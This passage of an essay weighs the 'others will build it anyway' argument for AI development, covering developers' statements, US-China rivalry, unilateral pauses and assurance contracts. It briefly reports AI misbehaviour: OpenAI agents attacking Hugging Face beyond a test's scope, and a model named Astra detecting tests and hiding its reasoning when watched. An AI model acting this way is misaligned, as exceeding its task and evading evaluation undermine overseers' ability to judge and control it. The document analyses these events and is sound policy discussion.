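This seems the most plausible view of the doctor, and it explains why her case is better than the gunman's. Twenty prisoners a month escape torture because she is there, while the gunman's victim is no better off being killed by him than by someone else. Her justification depends on those twenty, so if the prison stops letting her refuse anyone, she has the same excuse as the gunman and ought to leave.

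### Which versions survive

The table shows how these theories treat the three versions of the argument, assuming that the forecast about others is correct.

| Moral theory | It makes no difference, so we are excused | We would do it better, so we should | They would use it against us, so we must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Yes, if there are no bad side effects and no better option | Yes, if our involvement reduces the total harm | Only if the world as a whole does better |
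| Regan's co-operative version | Only after looking for willing partners | Only after looking for willing partners | Only after looking for willing partners, and if the world does better |
| Williams on integrity | Not as a sufficient reason | Sometimes, as with Jim, but not for George | Not settled by integrity alone |
| Constraints against grave harm | No, if the act itself breaks the constraint | Usually not, though some make exceptions when enough lives are at stake | Yes against an attacker, within limits on harm to bystanders |
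| Complicity | No, if we knowingly join in wrongdoing | Sometimes, but the complicity still counts against it | Depends on whether the shared project is justified defence |

The first version has the least support. Outside consequentialism, it works mainly for acts that are not seriously wrong, such as selling cigarettes that customers could buy next door. The second version can persuade people with very different moral views, but only if they have good evidence that taking part reduces the harm.

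The third version relies on self-defence instead of the permission premise, but a right of self-defence is mainly a right to use force against an attacker. A government that builds a dangerous AI system to protect itself from one rival also endangers people in countries that threaten nobody, and it would need a separate justification for that.

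## How AI developers and governments use the argument

Sam Altman used the "we would do it better" version of the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

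Altman drew a conclusion about Google from a forecast about humanity, but somebody may be bound to build powerful AI eventually even if Google isn't close to building it. He also didn't say why Google would be worse. Musk gave a reason the following year, when he wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Neither man mentioned in these emails that a new competitor might make Google hurry.

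Private emails are better evidence of what people believed than public statements are. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains that many of these emails became public through the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. However, Altman was pitching a project to Musk, a rich man who distrusted Google, so his emails may partly reflect what he thought would persuade Musk.

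Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 and said its AI would be safer. This sequence resembles the earlier calculation in which three developers join a race one after another, each believing it is safer than the rest.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for building frontier models. Anthropic feared that competitive races would lead companies or nations to release untrustworthy systems, but mainly argued that safety researchers need these models to work on. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods don't work on small models. This reason still depends on rivals, because the dangers wouldn't need studying if nobody were going to build such systems.

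Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began releasing Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. This is a careful use of the substitution premise, since a release makes less difference when others have already released something similar. The software designer Andy Matuschak objects in his notes, *Anthropic*, that Anthropic's document doesn't discuss how other laboratories would react or the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, who would all be under pressure to go faster.

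### What Amodei changed his mind about

By January 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, relied much more heavily on what rivals would do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

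The forecast about companies is well supported, since the gaps between releases suggest that if one leading American developer dropped out, the others could replace it within about three months. The forecast about countries is harder to reconcile with Amodei's plan. He wanted to deny authoritarian states chips and the machines for making them, which he thought would slow them down for a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. But if a shortage of chips can hold China back for years, the democracies could slow down a good deal without losing their lead, and Amodei proposed only "a slight moderation".

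He also wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. Even if that is true, a company can't infer from it what a rival will do this year. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it complains about.

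Eight months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation. The table compares the three essays. Two of the September entries come from TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

| | January 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
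|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Untenable, and so is slowing substantially | Slow down, but don't halt | Infeasible and undesirable, but slow down enough to be safe |
| Rival companies | Would build it nearly as fast | Should agree on standards and limits to the pace | Can learn good practices from a leader, whose lead also speeds up the field |
| Authoritarian states | Would keep going, so deny them chips | Keep the lead over them as large as possible; a global agreement on pace is unlikely | Must not build AI first; seek cooperation with China but keep the chip controls |

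Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that didn't call for an attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

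Both reasons concern the danger, and neither suggests that rivals had become easier to stop. The change can still be consistent, because in the race models a higher risk of catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Bad news about safety is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement that wasn't worth seeking before.

His explanation of why nobody should have slowed down earlier also changed. In January he said that rivals would carry on. In September he said that the question had always been what people would do with the extra time, and that the models of 2023 were too weak for them to learn much from. He compared trying to make AI safe by studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection concerns the timing of a pause, and it would apply even if every rival had agreed to one.

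Harlan Stewart, whom Zvi quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should always act as if safety might be unsolvable unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The first statement is about how Anthropic should behave and the second is mostly about what governments should impose, so they aren't exact opposites. But Stewart is right that a company that waits for strong evidence of danger before slowing down will slow down later than one that waits for strong evidence of safety before going ahead.

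In the November essay, Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing the last of these, "we would stop". China would presumably still be building. So on his own account, what others will do isn't enough to justify going ahead, and the case also depends on Anthropic's judgement that it can make AI safe.

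### Would the other companies stop?

Several of Anthropic's rivals say they want to slow down too. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. After Amodei's September essay, Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support.

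If AI developers who say they favor a slowdown mean it, they are in an assurance game, and each is wrong to treat the others' progress as something it can't influence. AI Impacts asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all speak of both an arms race and a huge danger, can't agree to pause. Part of the answer is that Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. Another part is that developers can praise a slowdown without committing to one. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, said when he resigned in September that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). This is one insider's opinion.

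At the end of September, after leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Anthropic's Sarah Heck said "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the remark without her name in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Zvi reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than Amodei's. He thinks a leader can do more than other companies to improve the industry's habits, but he says in a footnote to the November essay that other companies can also improve them to some extent. The stronger claim would also be a bad rule for everyone to follow, because only one company can be first. If safety required first place, every developer that cared about safety would have to try to overtake the others.

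### Trump's answer and China's

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This remark includes no prediction about what China will do, and someone who believed it would want to build AI even if China had stopped. Truman, by contrast, asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb when he was deciding whether to build one.

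The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto also says in a blog post that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". This claim needs a better source, especially as The Decoder had used the same phrase in June in the title of an article about an earlier essay, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

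The newspaper's suspicion has some basis, because Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to keep their lead while they slow down. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) reports with some scorn that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would require China to accept permanent second place.

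The US and Chinese governments are nevertheless talking. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

### Is China racing?

China is certainly competing to build and sell good AI models. But the self-defence version of the argument holds only if a rival is trying to reach vastly more powerful AI before the United States and would use it to dominate others.

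China's published policies provide little evidence of such a plan. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption and aims for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither policy sets a date for AGI. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that could mean either AGI or general-purpose models.

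Some Chinese companies are more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Companies say such things partly to attract investors and staff, but American companies do this too, so it is not a good reason to doubt only the Chinese statements.

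Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. He thinks American companies and officials have promoted the idea, often in their own interest, and that it could cause such a race. The history of American policy gives his argument some support. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of AI turned into a concern about China in particular. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports to China. According to Transformer, it did so partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

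Those who believe there is a race can answer that a government's published plans aren't all of its plans. Nobody could have learned about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, from Soviet policy documents. China's leaders could also change course quickly and build on the work of companies that already aim at AGI. These are good reasons to watch China closely, but they don't show that it has already decided to race.

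China might be unable to win the AI race even if it is determined to. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies must lead in AI, but it also gives reasons to think their lead is secure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The essay *America First* goes further and says that only the United States can produce a frontier model.

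Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close to the leaders partly by smuggling chips and renting American ones in foreign data centres. Amodei also wants to stop them from training their own models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. But a laboratory that depends on distillation has less to copy when the leaders slow down, so it is less likely to overtake them.

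Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how big the lead would have to be, in which capabilities, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* adds that a government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries. That is true, but a government can also do both, so knowing a country's form of government isn't enough to tell how dangerous it would be to others.

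### Did the careful developers speed up the others?

Altman had proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made Google less cautious. Google's reaction is the best evidence that a new entrant can speed up its rivals. Within weeks of the release, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described a company presentation saying that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. The next month Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

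Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's managers had hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic may have sped up a rival even though it kept Claude from the public in 2022. The report relies on insiders' accounts, and OpenAI might have launched at about the same time anyway.

Reports that competition has shortened safety tests are anecdotal. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, whereas one had been given six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed people at or close to a single company. Nobody has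 published comparable figures for several developers over several years, so we can't tell whether tests become shorter as rivals catch up.

Amodei accepts that competition can make developers careless, but he says it can also make them more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. He also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, but he doesn't estimate by how much. That amount is x in the earlier calculation about entering a race, and without an estimate of it nobody can say whether Anthropic has made the world safer.

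Some public evidence suggests that safety practices spread between AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy setting out which safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. But governments and outside researchers had been pressing for such policies, so the companies may not have been copying Anthropic. As DiMaggio and Powell would point out, a company may also copy a policy because it looks responsible, whether or not it makes the models safer.

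Companies can copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. If rivals follow Anthropic because it is a leader, they may drop similar commitments too.

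## Stopping without waiting for rivals

Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone, but some people think that it should, along with every other company that takes the danger seriously. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers among people who worry about AI, attacked this view in early November 2026 in a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under his definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a long reply, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do. Its worried employees must resign, even if their job is to make AI safer. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China carries on.

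Alexander wants a pause, as long as rivals join it. His March 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, is a dialogue in which one speaker proposes a pause that America and China could both check, and the other keeps replying that America mustn't stop alone. The first speaker agrees that stopping alone wouldn't work, and adds that China has more reason than America to accept a joint pause because China is losing the race.

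### Alexander's argument

Pieced together from Mowshowitz's summary and one by another critic, Vitalik Buterin, the argument in *Against SURA* goes roughly like this:

1. The best outcome is a global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A.
2. A global pause probably won't happen, so much of our chance of surviving depends on Plan C, his name for everything we might do without one.
3. In Plan C, the developers that care most about alignment (making AI want what people want it to want) build up a lead. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they stop making it more powerful and spend their lead on alignment research. They release the result just before less careful rivals catch up.
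4. If the careful developers stop now, or their worried employees resign, nobody with a lead will want to spend it like this.
5. People should therefore work for Plan A without wrecking Plan C.

The fourth step relies on both the substitution and comparison premises, since it assumes that rivals will build superintelligence anyway and do it worse. Alexander also thinks SURA would make even a global pause less likely.

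Plan C also includes a pause, during which less careful rivals carry on. Alexander therefore accepts stopping while others race. He wants careful developers to stop near the end, when they have a lead they can use up, whereas supporters of SURA want them to stop now.

### Replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz accepts that much of our chance of survival may depend on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he objects to Alexander's comparison of helping to build frontier AI with merely using it. He says the comparison is just the argument "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", which he fully rejects. He thinks a large enough benefit might justify breaking the rule against building, but that people who break it shouldn't pretend they are doing nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin would say much the same about the prison doctor.

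Mowshowitz also doubts that SURA does harm at the margin. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if every worried employee resigned, but thinks one more resignation could easily help. This is plausible, because the first few protest resignations make the news and the hundredth probably doesn't. But a campaign that tells all worried employees to leave also seeks the hundredth resignation, so its supporters can't defend it only by pointing to the good done by the first few.

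Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that a company can reverse. A frontier developer would announce that it has stopped its big training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the developer would start training again.

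We need much less confidence in rivals to try a reversible pause than a permanent one. In the assurance game described earlier, refraining while the other side built left us 2 points worse off than building, and we had to be more than 67% sure that it would refrain. If a failed trial pause leaves us only a tenth as much worse off, or 0.2 points, and a successful one still gains us 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.2/(1 + 0.2), or about 17%. It is hard to choose how long to wait, because rivals need time to decide, but a rival that gains from our pause might spend months pretending to consider one of its own.

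Irving also denies that companies would agree more readily to a conditional pause, in which each promises to stop if the others do. He says such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. But a company following Irving's plan faces the same ambiguity later, when it has to judge whether its rivals have stopped. If it can't tell, it will still have paused for a while, whereas under a conditional promise it might never pause.

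Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that everybody thinks they are the good side. He compares Plan C with the cruder view that America should build powerful AI as fast as it can because it is America. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful, but says that in practice both plans amount to the claim that we are the good guys, so we should speed up to get there before the bad guys.

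Buterin cites one of Alexander's older essays against him. In it, Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Buterin says Plan C is the opposite of what Alexander admired then. A lead in AI does seem more like a punch than an argument, since it gives power to whoever has it. A race can grow if everyone reasons like this, as in the earlier example of three developers, each sure that it was the safest.

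But the rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act doesn't clearly favour SURA either. If everyone followed the rule "stop if you think AI may kill us all", the only developers left would be those who didn't think so, which is exactly what Alexander fears.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander that companies shouldn't stop alone, but largely because he thinks the danger is further off. His *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) argues that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years, partly because it would need robots to keep itself running afterwards. He says pausing now would throw away the lead that lets careful companies afford expensive precautions, and would later seem as silly as OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, sponsored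 the post, though Decker promises that this didn't influence his views.

Decker also argues that a pause until somebody solves alignment would never end, because nobody could be certain that an AI wasn't secretly plotting. The same problem applies to Plan C, since a developer spending its lead on alignment couldn't be certain that it had finished. But neither plan has to require certainty. Decker himself says that people understand each other well enough to talk, even though they can't prove that they do, and a pause could similarly end once the evidence of safety was good enough.

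### How big is the lead?

Plan C depends on a careful developer having a lead long enough to be useful. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's November essay, Amodei says the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These figures roughly match the gaps between past releases, so a careful company that wanted more than a few months for alignment research would need its American rivals to stop too.

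Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that a world with such a good version of the plan would be much better than the one he expects, and that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25%.

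A lead over China may last longer than these figures suggest if all the American companies slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. The article estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow the American companies. Because an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, the article concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

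This helps a country that wants to slow down alone, but it hardly helps a single company. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could still follow OpenAI and Google.

The size of the lead also affects when to stop. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would get about a month ahead. But if a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, it might make several months' progress in that month. A late pause would then use up much more of a developer's lead than an early one, which is a problem for a plan that saves its pause for the end. Alexander's best answer is that the careful developer would have automated researchers too, and could put them to work on alignment. He is already counting on AI to do much of that work.

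### What does a pause tell others?

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants American developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious about the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that America then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. America would resume development only if this failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

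A company that gives up revenue to slow down probably means it when it says AI is dangerous. That sacrifice is the main reason a pause is convincing. This creates a tension in Irving's proposal, because the features that limit a company's losses in a reversible pause also make the pause less convincing. A rival may also misread a pause, just as Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a trick.

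When someone stops, the people who notice may be voters and politicians rather than rivals. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, calls Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a tipping point in the public's concern about AI. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the resignation can't be the only cause, but it does seem to have got the attention of people who had ignored earlier warnings.

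### Are the people who leave replaced?

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. If Google can hire an equally good chip designer, his departure won't slow AI down much, but it won't harm Plan C much either. Losing a safety researcher could harm it more, because the replacement might be just as clever but less willing to tell a manager that a model isn't ready.

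Alexander's argument therefore works best for people whose caution is hard to replace, and poorly for capable engineers whose caution never affects a decision. Under SURA, as he defines it, both should leave. Nobody in the dispute gives figures on how quickly companies replace either kind of employee, or how careful the replacements are.

Employees can also switch to different work at the same company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. This slows its capabilities work while keeping the people Plan C needs, much as Irving suggests.

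### How hard is alignment?

Most of the disagreement about Plan C is over whether SURA would raise the chance of a global pause enough to justify making Plan C less likely to succeed. To use invented numbers, suppose our chance of survival is 95% with a global pause and 75% under Plan C. Suppose also that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening without SURA, and that SURA would reduce our chance of survival under Plan C to 60%. SURA is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to at least about 49%, which seems far too much to hope for.

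Now suppose alignment is so hard that Plan C has only a 20% chance of success, and SURA reduces this by the same proportion, to 16%. Raising the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15% would then be enough to make up for that loss. Someone who thinks Plan C will probably fail has little to lose by giving it up. Two people who disagree only about Plan C's chance of success can therefore reach opposite conclusions about SURA.

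Experts disagree widely about the risk. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member and former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if we build AI as fast and as easily as we can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He says AI companies don't yet have a reliable way to stop their models from cheating, and thinks we should probably slow down now. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz is unsure, but thinks a 90% chance of doom is easy to defend.

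If Lifland is right, the research would need far more time than a careful company's lead of a few months or a reversible pause of similar length would provide. The pause could still be worth trying, because its main purpose would be to persuade others to stop for longer.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more safety testing, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

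Rodriguez calls the pause admirable but says it left the main problem unsolved. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. A few weeks evidently wasn't long enough to find a reliable way of testing such a model, though it may be long enough to fix a security hole.

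Anthropic's pause began in November and delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller experiments continued, and he expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work.

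Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November, and says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The releases provide very little evidence of how Google will respond to Anthropic, because Amodei didn't announce the delay until 30 November, after all four were out. Freedom Bunker nevertheless presents them as a sign that Google isn't slowing down. OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which isn't the same as pausing.

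How much the delay hurts Anthropic won't be clear for months either. A model that starts pretraining in January instead of November will also come out later, and customers won't be able to compare it with what Google and OpenAI are selling until then. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic doesn't always do the right thing and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

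These pauses show that a leading developer can delay its most important training run for several weeks without ruining itself. But a company can keep its engineers busy for six weeks, and most customers won't leave over a delay they can't yet see. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised $81.3 billion when it went public eleven days before Amodei's announcement. None of this would necessarily be true of a year-long pause.

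OpenAI and Anthropic stopped to fix their own problems, and planned to start again when they had made enough progress, whatever their rivals did. Neither used its pause to test whether others would follow, which is what Irving proposes. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. An extension of several months could use up its whole lead over the other American companies, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to keep waiting while it fell behind.

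## How conditional commitments work

A developer that would lose too much by pausing alone may still be willing to pause with its rivals. It can make a conditional commitment, promising to pause if, and only if, certain others do. If nobody else is willing, it never has to stop, so it needn't fear being the only one.

Suppose there are five developers. A developer that pauses loses 3 points, but each pause makes the race less dangerous, which gives every developer 1 point, including the one that pauses.

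| Developers pausing | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 1 |
| Two | −1 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 3 |
| Four | 1 | 4 |
| Five | 2 | – |

All five developers would gain by pausing together. But a developer that pauses loses 3 and gets back only 1 from its own pause, so whatever the others do, it is better off by 2 if it continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and expecting the others to pause wouldn't be enough to solve it.

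An assurance contract can give each of five developers a reason to agree to pause. Suppose the contract requires all five to pause once all five have signed, and binds nobody until then. If anyone refuses, everyone gets a payoff of 0. If they all sign, each gets 2. Signing can't leave a developer worse off than refusing, and it makes the developer better off if the other four sign. A developer can't get 4 by refusing while the others pause, because the others won't pause without its signature.

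### Five signatures or four

A contract that needs all five signatures gives each developer a veto. Suppose each has a 10% chance of refusing, perhaps because its owner doesn't believe in the danger. If these refusals are independent, the chance that all five sign is only 59%. A developer that knows the others need its signature can also demand something in return.

If four signatures are enough, the chance that the agreement takes effect rises to 92%. But when exactly four developers sign, each of them gets 1, while the fifth gets 4 without pausing. Everyone is still better off than with no agreement, and the total gain is 8, compared with 10 if all five pause. However, each developer would like to be the fifth, because if the other four are about to sign, it gets 4 by refusing and only 2 by joining.

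Too many developers may therefore refuse to sign. If they decide without consulting each other and each signs with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when that probability is 2/3, because signing and refusing then leave a developer equally well off on average. The contract then gets the four signatures it needs only 46% of the time.

People may also reject a profitable agreement because it lets others free ride. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy reports experiments in which players first voted on how many members an agreement needed. Voting worked very well when the best result required everyone to take part. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements, possibly because they thought the free riding was unfair. A developer that would gain 1 while its rival gained 4 might also block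 an agreement, especially if the rival could use its gain to overtake it.

The parties don't all need the same threshold. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, study a scheme in which each party says "I will contribute if at least k of us do" and chooses its own k. In the example, a developer that asks for at least four pausers, including itself, can't end up worse off. One that would lose only 1.5 by pausing could safely ask for two. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people choose only safe promises like these and keep adjusting them, they settle on an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But four developers pausing while the fifth carries on is also such an outcome, so the scheme doesn't get rid of free riders.

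### Paying people to sign

Alexander Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) describes a town that must build a six-foot dyke to hold back a flood. A resident's work may be wasted if too few others help, and he may prefer to stay at home if enough others do. The mayor can solve both problems by announcing that work will start only if everybody agrees to take part. However, a contract that needs everyone's signature can still fail, even when everyone would gain from it.

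But a townsman who thinks that his neighbour will refuse has no reason to agree. If he must walk to the town hall to sign, he is better off staying at home, and then his neighbour has no reason to go either. So there is an equilibrium in which nobody signs. If signing takes no effort, a group of 25 people has more than 33 million equilibria, and the town is flooded in all but one of them.

Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays the signers if too few people sign. Suppose a foundation promises 0.5 to each developer that signs the five-party contract if any of the others refuses. A signer now gets 2 if all five sign and 0.5 if they don't, while a developer that refuses gets 0. Signing is better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. All five should therefore sign, and the foundation should never have to pay. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a promise to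 repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent the bank run that would make the promise expensive.

With a threshold of four, signing is no longer dominant, because a developer that is sure the other four will sign does better by refusing. But the bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, since a developer that expects the contract to fail will want to sign and collect it. In the example, a bonus of 1 raises the probability that each developer signs from 67% to 76%, and the probability of an agreement from 46% to 65%.

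Experiments have found effects in the same direction. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises one by Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas about buyers who need several people's property for one project. Several owners had to agree before any sale went through and, like the fifth developer, an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had increased the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

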